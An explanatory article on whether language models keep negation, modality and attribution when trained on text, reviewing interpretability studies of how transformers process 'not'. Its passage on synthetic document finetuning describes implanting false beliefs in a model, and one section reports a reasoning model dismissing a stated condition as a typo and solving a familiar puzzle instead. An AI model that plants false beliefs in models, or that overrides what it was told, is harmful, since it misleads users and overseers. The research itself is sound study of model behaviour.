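# Why language models learn the content of a sentence but can lose its negation, modality and attribution

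## What is a logical operator, and what would it mean for training to lose one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from the enormous amount of writing it was trained on. That writing often includes claims that the writer does not assert, as when a journalist reports a denial, a scientist raises a possibility or an encyclopedia describes a hoax. Someone who read "The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe" and remembered only an unsafe bridge would have forgotten that the minister denied it. The idea that training on such sentences does something similar to a language model, or "loses the operators", is a hypothesis to be tested, and it covers several different faults that need different tests.

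### One content under several operators

The hypothesis relies on a distinction from the philosophy of language between a sentence's content and its operators. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, observed that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be recognizably the same proposition, and named the point after the logician Gottlob Frege. Content here means the proposition a sentence is about, regardless of whether anyone asserts, denies, doubts or reports it. An operator is an expression, such as "not", "possibly" or "according to the ministry", that changes how a reader should take that content.

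| Treatment of the content | Example | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The bridge is unsafe. | The writer holds that it is unsafe. |
| Negated | The bridge is not unsafe. | The writer holds that it is safe. |
| Made possible | The bridge may be unsafe. | The writer leaves the matter open and takes the danger to be a real possibility. |
| Supposed | If the bridge is unsafe, the town will close it. | Nothing about the bridge, only what would follow. |
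| Attributed | The ministry says that the bridge is unsafe. | The ministry holds that it is unsafe. The writer takes no position. |
| Attributed and negated | The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe. | The minister holds that it is safe. The writer takes no position. |

The right-hand column follows the practice of FactBank, a collection of news text in which annotators recorded how certain each event is, and according to whom. Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, told annotators to strip negation and modality (the marking of a content as possible, necessary, hypothetical or uncertain) from the sentence until a neutral version of the event remained. They then had to work out how each source would answer if asked whether the event happened. In doubtful cases, the test is whether the writer could add a given continuation without contradiction. A writer can add "but most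 probably it isn't" to "The bridge may be unsafe", but would contradict themselves by adding it to "The bridge is probably unsafe". Either "and so it is" or "but it isn't" can follow "The ministry says that the bridge is unsafe", so the writer of that sentence has committed to neither.

In "The ministry knows that the bridge is unsafe", the writer vouches for the claim that the bridge is unsafe. With "says" instead of "knows", the writer would only be reporting the claim. The writer still vouches for it in "The ministry does not know that the bridge is unsafe", because "not" negates only the knowing. A system that only registered a "not" somewhere in the sentence would misread it. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, separate polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) from the degree of certainty. Attribution specifies whose certainty it is.

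In logic an operator has a fixed meaning. "Not" turns a truth into a falsehood whatever the sentence is about, and "possibly" has formal rules of its own. Attribution and hedging are operators only in a loose sense, because what a reader should conclude from them depends on who is speaking and about what. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) measured how much this matters by asking ten ordinary readers per sentence whether the events in 642 FactBank sentences had happened or would happen. At least six readers agreed on 500 of the sentences. Within those, negation caused little trouble. The FactBank annotators had marked 153 events as certainly not the case, and the readers put 146 of them in the same class. Attribution caused more disagreement. Going by the text alone, the author had not committed to 156 of the events, but the readers judged 94 of these certain to have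 happened, mostly because they believed a named source, and left only 21 open.

This makes it harder to tell whether a model has lost an operator. A model that trains on "The ministry says that the bridge is unsafe" and afterwards treats the bridge as unsafe may have lost the attribution, or it may have believed the ministry, as most readers would, because the ministry ought to know. That second explanation is much less plausible for a flat negation in the writer's own voice. The minister's denial is an intermediate case, since a reader who distrusts ministers may well become more worried about the bridge after reading it.

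### How a transformer processes a sentence and learns from it

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running vector at each token position, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer ℓ is

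h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ + FeedForward_ℓ

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "unsafe", each head computes a weight for every token so far and copies in information from the tokens with high weights, so the vector there can include information about "denied". The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately, and it seems to do much of the recall of facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

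This design has no separate channel for operators. "Denied" and "unsafe" are both tokens that contribute to the same vectors. Whether "denied" changes how the model processes "unsafe" depends entirely on what the layers have learned.

That learning consists of adjustments to the weights, the billions of numbers that fix what the layers compute. The usual objective is the next-token loss, summed over the tokens of the training text:

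L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1 where it appears in the minister's sentence, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.7. Each gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, based on how the loss would change with that weight. The loss has no term for whether the minister was right or whether the newspaper endorsed the claim. The model is trained to predict "unsafe" just as it would be in a plain assertion, and arguments that operators are harder to learn than contents start from this fact.

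Pretraining applies this loss to a large body of general text. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, usually by finetuning on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores given to its own answers. Each of these stages changes the weights. When a user pastes the newspaper article into a conversation, the model processes it without changing its weights, so the article has no effect once it is out of the prompt.

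### Three ways to fail

A model can misread an operator in its prompt. For example, the prompt might contain an article in which a minister denies that a bridge is dangerous, but the model's internal vectors represent the bridge the same way they would if the minister had confirmed the danger.

A model can also represent the operator and then not use it. The step by which represented information reaches the answer is called the readout, and in *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a case where it fails. They gave six openly available models 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, with negated prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models favored the right answer on 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, which is about chance. They completed the example with "bird". Yet in more than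 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the balance between the two candidate answers toward the correct one. The negation did affect the models' output, but often too weakly to reverse their preference.

Finally, training can store the content in the weights without its operator. If someone asks the trained model whether the bridge is unsafe, without the article in the prompt, it answers yes because it was trained on the article, even though the article only denied that the bridge was unsafe.

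Each of these faults needs its own evidence. A model could interpret every denial in its prompts correctly and still learn denied claims without their denials in training, since a test on prompts doesn't change the weights. A model that does poorly on fill-in-the-blank negations might still learn a correction well if the training text also supplies the right answer. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to treat prompts and weights separately. It compares giving a model false claims in a persuasive prompt with synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many generated documents that present a claim as fact. Both methods made the model use the claims. When challenged, the prompted model often gave them up, while the finetuned model mostly kept all but the most implausible.

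It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it failed to store an operator or failed to retrieve it. If the trained model calls the bridge unsafe but correctly reports a denial when asked what the minister said, then its weights did store the operator, and the model failed to retrieve it when asked about the bridge. A study that asks only about the bridge would count this as lost negation.

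### What the tools for looking inside can show

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether a sentence's content was asserted or denied. If the probe works on new sentences, the vectors contain something that separates asserted content from denied content. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls what else follows "less obvious". The probe may be detecting only the word "denied", and nothing about how the content should be taken. Barez and colleagues also stress that later layers may never use the information. They recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, and then erasing the information to see whether the model behaves differently. A change in behaviour suggests that the model was using the information, but no change proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.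 A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent.

Activation patching changes a model's internal vectors, whereas a probe only reads them. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one vector with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that vector was sufficient to carry the difference, but it may not have been necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how easily a component can be one without the other. Copying a vector from a run that works into one that doesn't tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. When a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one won't bring it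 back. Breaking one won't stop the behaviour if the other can produce it alone, and some models have backup components that partly compensate when a researcher disables the main one.

Patching also traces only the difference between the chosen prompts. Swapping between "The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe" and "The minister confirmed that the bridge is unsafe" can locate the operator, but not the parts of the model that deal with bridges, because both prompts activate them alike. The conclusion applies only to prompts of that kind. It can also depend on technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a study of models with up to six billion parameters, found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

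The logit lens multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Researchers can use it to watch an answer form from layer to layer. But an intermediate vector may not be in the format the matrix is built for. Barez and colleagues also class the method as correlational, because it shows at most that the listed words can be recovered from the vector, and the model may not have used them. The method is also poorly suited to studying operators, since an attribution may change how a model treats the attributed content without making any particular next word more likely.

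All these methods examine a model while it processes a prompt. If the prompt includes the article, they show how the model reads it in context. To find out what the model retained from training on the article, researchers have to apply them to the trained model without the article in the prompt.

### Belief as a measure of behaviour

The belief rate is the share of a model's answers that treat a given claim as true. It measures behaviour, so saying that a model believes something need not imply that it has a mind.

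It also depends heavily on the questions. Slocum and colleagues asked models directly about the false claims they had been trained on, but also set tasks where a claim mattered only incidentally. For example, they trained a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, then had it write software for a smart oven. They also told models to distrust what they had learned, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the facts, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. The results were not always consistent. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

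The published rates exclude questions the models declined to answer. On events later than the original training data, the finetuned model declined about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. Some of the false claims were plausible enough that the original model already tended to accept them, so omitting its rates as a baseline would overstate the effect of finetuning.

Probes offer a second kind of evidence, but behavioural evidence is still needed. Slocum and colleagues could train probes to tell most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but warned that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". For example, the generated documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe may be detecting that difference.

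We can test whether training loses an operator by comparing three copies of one model: one with no further training, one trained on a plain assertion of the claim, and one trained on text that negates it. If the copy trained on negations has a belief rate at or below that of the untrained copy, the operator survived. If its rate rises to that of the copy trained on assertions, the operator had no effect on the answers. A rate in between means the operator was weakened. Testing attribution requires one more copy, trained on the same attributed sentence but with a notoriously unreliable source. A rise in belief after training on "The ministry says that the bridge is unsafe" may be sensible trust, and it begins to look like loss only if the unreliable source produces just as large a rise.

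## How does a transformer compute "not"?

When the models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", some part of the network responded to "not", but another part outweighed that response. Accuracy alone can't locate either part, so Zhou and colleagues also needed to measure the response to "not".

### Measuring a response that is too weak

For each question they fixed two one-word answers: y₊, which is right for the affirmative prompt, and y₋, which is right for the negated one. One affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with "frog" as y₊. The negated prompt has "not" in place of "indeed", and y₋ is "dog". If ℓ_P(t) is the logit that the model gives to word t after prompt P, its preference for a over b is

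Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b)

The model is accurate on a negated prompt P₋ if Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > 0, which means that "dog" beats "frog". It is sensitive to the negation if

Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > Δ(P₊; y₋, y₊)

which means that "dog" does better against "frog" with the "not" than without it. Suppose "frog" leads by 4 logits after the affirmative prompt and by 1 after the negated prompt. "Frog" has gone from about 55 times as probable as "dog" to less than 3 times as probable, so the model is sensitive. It still gives the wrong answer.

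Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a shift of any size in the right direction counts. But when Zhou and colleagues swapped the two answers for arbitrary words 500 times, the average shift never matched the one for the real answers, so the shifts were not noise. Accuracy on the negated prompts stayed poor even when they averaged the logits of several acceptable answers, so an unlucky choice of "dog" over some other animal doesn't explain it. With averaging, the six models were right on 53 to 64% of the negated prompts, up from 45 to 58%, and still right on 89 to 97% of the affirmative ones.

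### The path of "not" through Llama-3.1-8B

A model can complete many prompts by adding up the effects of individual words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each independently raise the score of "Italy". This doesn't work for "not an amphibian". "Not" can go with any concept, so by itself it favors no particular animal, and "amphibian" raises the scores of animals like frogs. The model has to combine the two words, and Zhou and colleagues describe two ways it could do so. In suppression, it would raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians. In construction, it would build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the scores of, say, mammals. They looked for both in Mistral-7B and in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

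In the early layers of Llama, attention copies information about "not" to the phrase it negates. The researchers took the vectors at the last token of that phrase, reduced them to two dimensions and trained a linear classifier to separate negated from affirmative prompts. From layer 4 onward, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts. Like any probe, it may have detected only the presence of the word "not". But "not" comes before the phrase, so attention must have copied that information to the last token.

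The information must then reach the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To find out which layers move it there, the researchers disabled attention at that position in a few neighboring layers at a time. Their method, attention sinking, lets a head attend only to the first token and its own position. This is a fairly gentle intervention, since the last position already gives those two places 64 to 80% of its attention on average. Disabling the layers around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Patching also pointed to these layers, since right answers flipped to wrong ones when the researchers replaced the attention outputs there with those from the affirmative prompt.

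These layers add information about what the negated phrase means, not just a marker for "not". Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to list the ten words that each attention output raised most. The list included "solid" for "not gas", "inland" for "not located near the ocean", and "America" for "not in Asia". Using a second language model to check the lists for layers 10 to 18, they found at least one word related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts, most often in layer 14. The same check on the ten most lowered words found signs of suppression, such as "Europeans" after "not in Europe", for just over 30%. The researchers conclude that the model both constructs the meaning of the negated phrase and suppresses words tied to what is being negated, and that construction plays the larger part.

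The 80% figure comes from a lenient test. A case counts if even one of the ten words in any of nine layers is related, and the instructions to the second model include an example in which "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". "Solid" and "inland" are stronger evidence, since they are opposites of the negated phrases and don't appear in the prompts. It's also unclear where the model combines the negation with the word it negates. The vector at "gas" may already represent "solid" before layer 14 copies it, or the heads in layer 14 may convert it as they copy.

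The feed-forward layers from about layer 17 to layer 25 then seem to turn the negated concept into specific answers. The researchers examined these layers with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few recurring components. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component in layer 21 raised the model's scores for "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not gases at room temperature, one in layer 22 raised the scores for "metal" and "silver". The evidence is weakest for this step, because the researchers inspected about 50 components for each of 20 prompts and found only 13 that they could interpret, in 8 of the prompts.

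### What switching off late attention recovers

If layer 14 brings "solid" to the answer position, something must counteract it in the many cases where the model answers with a gas. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention around layer 17 of Llama, accuracy on negated prompts went up. They attribute this to shortcut heads. A shortcut is a simple association that usually predicts the next word, as "fly" predicts "bird". It fails when an operator reverses the meaning. They trace the bias toward shortcuts to pretraining. To measure its effect, they then disabled attention from a chosen layer through the last layer in all six models.

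| Model | Right on affirmative prompts | Right on negated prompts | Right on negated prompts, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
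| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The gains range from 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts, which is already close to its full value by that layer, falls only slightly. Skipping the late layers helped less, bringing Llama only to 53.6%. That makes sense if the late feed-forward layers help produce the right answer while some of the attention heads in the same layers work against it.

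These results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried every layer and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the same prompts. Even so, about a third of the negated prompts go wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. The shortcut heads account for part of the failure. In the remaining cases, the signal for "not Y" was presumably too weak or missing.

Researchers have also found the middle layers to be important in a much smaller and older model, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) took pairs such as "can jump" and "cannot jump" and copied the output of single attention heads from the affirmative sentence into the negated one. A few heads in layers 4 to 6 had most of the effect. This is reasonable evidence for where GPT-2 handles negation, but the study offers only weak evidence for how. It scores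 each pair by the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and counts a positive score as a failure. But a model that understands "not" should find "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which gives a positive score. Switching the heads off also raised the score on the study's own sentences and very slightly lowered it, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a set of more natural ones. The researchers suggest that the heads carry a bias toward affirmative statements on the study's own sentences, but then switching them off should have lowered the score there.

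### Anything but Madrid

The prompts so far exclude a whole class of things, such as amphibians or gases. A negation can also exclude a single answer, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is correct. Kim, Koo and Lim had already pointed out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that this is difficult to test, because a model that gets a negated question wrong may have mishandled the negation or may never have known the fact.

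Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by counting only the questions that a model answered correctly without the negation. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing collections covering real-world facts, reasoning about invented people and places, and questions about images. The negated prompts used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Six open models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answered the two versions separately. A language model then judged whether the two answers meant the same. On a sample of these decisions, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time.

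The models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. Llama 3.1-8B, this time in its post-trained version, did so most often, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind (87 to 98%), for example another city when the question asked for a capital. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

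### Less Madrid, more Paris

To see what happens inside, Yoon and colleagues started with cases where the negation worked, mostly in Gemma 3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google. They needed a scale for the effect of an intervention. Let g be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. If an intervention on the negated prompt changes g to g_int, the shift is

shift = (g_neg − g_int) / (g_neg − g_orig)

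where g_neg and g_orig are the gaps after the untouched negated and original prompts. A shift of 0% means that the intervention did nothing, and 100% means that it cancelled the whole effect of the negation on the two answers.

The early steps look like those in Llama. Replacing what travels directly from "not" to the last position gives a shift of just 1.3%, so very little information takes this path. More goes first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of" (15.1%, in layers 8 to 11), which then pass it on to the last position (21.9%, in layers 22 to 25).

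Negation changes the vector at the last position in nearly the same way whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues subtracted that vector for each original prompt from the vector for its negated version, and the differences pointed in much the same direction across questions with different answers. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect alignment. This shared direction looks more like a general instruction to answer differently than a specific answer such as "Paris" or "blue", and the researchers call it the negation signal. Subtracting it at layer 24 brought the original answer back in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when they subtracted nothing.

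Other models show the effect less clearly. Subtracting the signal at layer 24 raised the rate from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B but had no effect in Llama 3.1-8B. The effect in Llama was strongest at layer 13, close to where Zhou and colleagues found the decisive attention in its base version. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different prompts and methods.

In Gemma, the signal makes some attention heads in later layers attend less to "Spain", the word from which they would normally get "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and keep the answer within the category of cities. Some neurons in the feed-forward layers then make particular candidates, such as Paris, more likely. To test whether these parts matter, the researchers reset five of the heads to their values from the original prompt. This gave a shift of 21%, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads.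 Resetting 256 of the neurons gave 25%, compared with almost nothing for random ones, and resetting both the heads and the neurons gave 35%. This is strong evidence that the parts contribute, but it leaves most of the effect of negation unexplained.

The components' roles also overlap more than the description suggests. Removing the output of one head described as supporting the category raised the original answer's log-probability by 1.47 and lowered the alternative's by 0.49, so this head was also suppressing the original answer. Resetting the neurons that supposedly promote an alternative raised the original answer's log-probability by 4.05 and lowered the alternative's by 2.47. Under negation, then, these neurons normally lower Madrid, the original answer, more than they raise Paris, the alternative.

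Yoon and colleagues infer that the model weakens the original answer, whatever it was, and falls back on a default, rather than using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. Their evidence is that the neurons tended to favor the same candidates within a category even when the original answers differed. If the default is also the original answer, the model should tend to repeat it. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and collection, repetition was more common where the model's most frequent answer under negation was also the original answer. Part of this may be built into the comparison, because repeated answers count toward the most frequent answer. If a model repeats "football" for many athletes, that alone can make "football" its most frequent answer. The evidence from the neurons doesn't have this problem and seems to support the claim better.

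### What happens when the model says Madrid anyway

The same changes occur in the failed cases, but they are smaller. One head in layer 31 normally attends to words like "Spain". Its attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when Gemma repeated it. The difference persists within the 150 questions where the outcome depended on the wording of the negation (8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures), so it doesn't just reflect a difference between easy and hard questions.

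These heads keep fetching "Madrid", but an intervention suggests that they are only a small part of why Gemma says it. Yoon and colleagues took 606 failed cases and blocked everything that five such heads brought in from words like "Spain". Gemma still repeated the original answer in 95% of them. Doubling the change that negation makes in the 256 neurons lowered this to 59%, and doing both lowered it to 58%. A stronger correction can apparently fix many of the failures, but it has to act mainly on the neurons. The researchers use this finding to design a corrective training method.

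They also suggest that confident answers survive negation so often because the correction has more support to overcome. That would fit the behavior, but they didn't find the stronger retrieval one might expect. On the original prompts, the heads gave no more support to the answers that Gemma later repeated than to those it later changed. The same was true in three other models, and in the smallest, the repeated answers got clearly less support. The extra support for a confident answer may come from elsewhere in the network, or confidence may be related to repetition for some other reason.

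### Construction or a default answer?

In Zhou and colleagues' account, Llama builds a concept for "not gas", but late attention heads that follow a shortcut override it. In Yoon and colleagues' account, Gemma suppresses the original answer and promotes a stock alternative, and it fails if it does this too weakly. Yoon and colleagues present theirs as a finer analysis that finds the fault in the negation mechanism itself rather than in a competing one. Much of the difference between the two accounts could come from the tasks.

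"Not a gas" leaves a small, meaningful category of solids and liquids. Texts often contrast these states, so a model has many chances to learn a representation for that category. "Not Madrid" covers every other city in the world, and no concept unites them apart from the exclusion. A stock answer like "Paris" is about the best a model can do, and it's correct whenever the question isn't about France. A network could easily do both, constructing a representation of the remainder when a class has a natural opposite and using a default answer when a single item is negated.

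The studies also measure suppression differently. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the negated prompt and tested whether attention actively pushed related words to the bottom of the vocabulary. That test would miss a head that simply stops fetching "frog". Yoon and colleagues compared each negated prompt with its original, so a head that fetches less counts as suppression. The first method would therefore find little suppression in a model that handles negation mostly by fetching related words less.

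Some of the constructed concepts might be defaults. "Inland" is clearly a response to "near the ocean" and is unlikely to be a default. "America" after "not in Asia" could be an opposite, or it could be the model's usual answer when a place is called for. Changing only the excluded place could show which it is. A default would stay the same for "not in Asia" and "not in Africa", and would also appear for "not in America", where it is wrong.

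A late head that still retrieves "Madrid" despite the negation could be described as a shortcut head or as a case of insufficient suppression, and I see no experiment here that would distinguish the two.

The interventions differ mainly in size. Blocking five heads from attending to words like "Spain" changed 5% of Gemma's failures, while disabling all attention in the second half of Llama produced a net gain in correct answers equal to about a third of its errors.

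Neither account implies that the negated content disappears from the network, and studies of instructions such as "do not mention X" suggest that it remains. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found early layers that suppress the forbidden word and a few heads in the middle layers that amplify it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measures how well a concept can be recovered from a model's internal vectors. Recovery was best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far worse when the concept was absent. These studies tested instructions to avoid a word rather than denials of a claim, but both have to name what they rule out.

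### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Hardly anyone would ask this question outside a test. A model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. In that case, answering "Madrid" is weak evidence of whether it can process negation.

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) made an older version of this objection in *Context Matters*. They argued that a bare sentence like "Birds cannot fly" is a poor test, because someone looking at an ostrich might well say it. Similarly, *Contrary to Expectations* describes experiments in which people found a negative sentence easier to process when the context had strongly suggested what it denied, for example that a boy's T-shirt would be dirty.

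Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore gave their models some context, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to", followed by a blank. They chose the verb separately for each model and sentence to control how likely the model was to produce it anyway. Their best model, a RoBERTa model further trained on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases. When the first sentence said that the person did the activity as often as possible, it repeated the verb in about 52%. When the second sentence was about Cleopatra, who unlike the first person does like the activity in the blank, it repeated the verb more than 85% of the time, so it wasn't merely avoiding any verb near a "not".

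So context can make a large difference, but how likely the answer was still mattered. The same model repeated the excluded verb in almost 14% of cases when that verb was its top prediction for the person, and in under 3% when it was a less likely one. For a version of BERT, the figures were almost 40% and about 2%. These are small models that fill in blanks, so the numbers don't apply to current systems, but the pattern resembles the link between confidence and repetition in the newer study.

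The slip objection also predicts that link, because the surer a model is that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more a stray "not" looks like a typing error. Yoon and colleagues used a language model to screen the questions, but they told it to judge grammar and meaning and not to reject a question for being unusual, so their quality checks don't rule this out. The weaker internal changes in the failed cases don't settle it either, because a model that noticed the "not" and discounted it might show the same changes as one that processed it too weakly.

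There is some evidence against the objection. One of the six collections uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and all eight models changed their answers less often on these than on the questions about facts. This is weak evidence, because few people would begin a sentence that way and because the statements and questions cover different facts. The prompts of Zhou and colleagues are better evidence. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" is ordinary wording, and the models they tested were base models, which have not been trained as assistants and so should be less likely to guess what a user meant. They still got about half of the negated prompts wrong.

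Comparing the wordings would test this directly. Nobody types "by no means" by accident, as they might "not", so a model that was correcting slips should repeat itself less often after "by no means". The headline rates pool all four wordings. Yoon and colleagues also built prompts that instructed the model to choose an incorrect option, which would have made the request unmistakable, but left them out of the final set. Until someone separates these cases, the 37 to 71% is best read as how often models give the usual answer to an unusual question, whatever the reason. Some of those answers are probably sensible guesses about what the user wanted.

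### Answers without reasoning

Neither study tests whether models handle negation better when they write out their reasoning before answering, as current models often do. This should help, because a model that first wrote "The capital is Madrid, so any other city will do" could use that sentence to rule out Madrid, which its neurons apparently don't do. Zhou and colleagues scored only the next word, so their models couldn't write out any reasoning first. Yoon and colleagues don't say whether their models could reason before answering, and they measured the mechanism at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their account therefore applies to a model's immediate response, and the repetition rates could be lower if the same models reasoned first.

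Reasoning doesn't always prevent these errors, though. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs. In its written reasoning, a model dismissed this deliberate statement as a typo, and it solved the Tower of Hanoi instead. In another problem, the model changed a "permanently infertile" pair of rabbits to "temporarily infertile", which let it use the usual calculation of how rabbits multiply.

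Jang and colleagues also compared the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the altered mathematics problems. They counted only attempts in which the model showed early on that it understood the new condition. The ordinary model solved 59% of the altered competition problems and the reasoning model 49%. On a second set, they solved 56% and 48%. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the gap may be due to chance. Both models date from before mid-2025, and many of the altered conditions weren't negations. Still, about half of the reasoning model's counted attempts went wrong after it had read the condition correctly.

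## Do models represent the truth of negated sentences, and do their answers use it?

Judging whether a finished sentence is true is a different task from completing one. To classify "The city of Paris is not in Japan" as true, a model has to combine what it has learned about Paris with the "not". If it does, its internal vectors should contain a truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain a "not". Researchers first found truth directions using affirmative statements, and probes built on these directions often labelled true negated statements false and false ones true.

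### Four sentences about Paris

In affirmative statements, truth coincides with association. A sentence like "Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and country it names belong together, whereas its negation is true exactly when they don't. Training a probe only on affirmative statements therefore can't separate truth from association, and the probe may pick up either, or a mixture.

Suppose a model's vector for a statement about a city and a country has just two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it isn't.

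| Statement | True? | Vector | Score along t_A | Score along t_G | Score along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 | −16 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 | −16 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 | 16 |

The affirmative truth direction, t_A, is the average vector of the true affirmative statements minus that of the false ones. The negated truth direction, t_N, is the same difference for negated statements:

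t_A = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

t_N = (1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (2, −4)

Adding the two keeps what they share, which gives the general direction t_G. Subtracting them keeps what reverses under negation, which gives the polarity-dependent direction t_P:

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N = (4, 0)

t_P ∝ t_A − t_N = (0, 8)

The sign ∝ means that only the direction matters, not the length. We score a statement along a direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The true statement "Paris is not in Japan" scores 1 × 2 + (−2) × 4 = −6 along t_A, while the false "Paris is not in France" scores 6. A probe that uses t_A therefore gets negated statements consistently wrong, rather than performing at chance. The general direction classifies all four statements correctly.

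Researchers often call t_P the polarity direction, but it doesn't indicate whether a statement contains "not", because anything that "not" adds equally to true and false statements cancels in the subtraction. In this example, t_P represents only association.

The affirmative probe t_A starts to work on negated statements once the truth signal is stronger than the association signal. If truth has strength g and association has strength p, the cosine similarity between t_A and t_N is (g² − p²)/(g² + p²). This is −0.6 here, but would be 0 if the strengths were equal and 0.6 if truth were twice as strong as association.

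A probe trained only on negated statements can classify them perfectly even if the model has registered only which things belong together, such as Paris and France. The probe can learn to label a negated statement false when the things it mentions are associated and true when they aren't. It would still be perfect if the model also marked the presence of "not", since the marker shifts every negated statement by the same amount. Showing that the model has combined the fact with the "not" requires a single direction that ranks true statements above false ones among both affirmative and negated statements, which association alone can't provide.

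### From failed probes to a second direction

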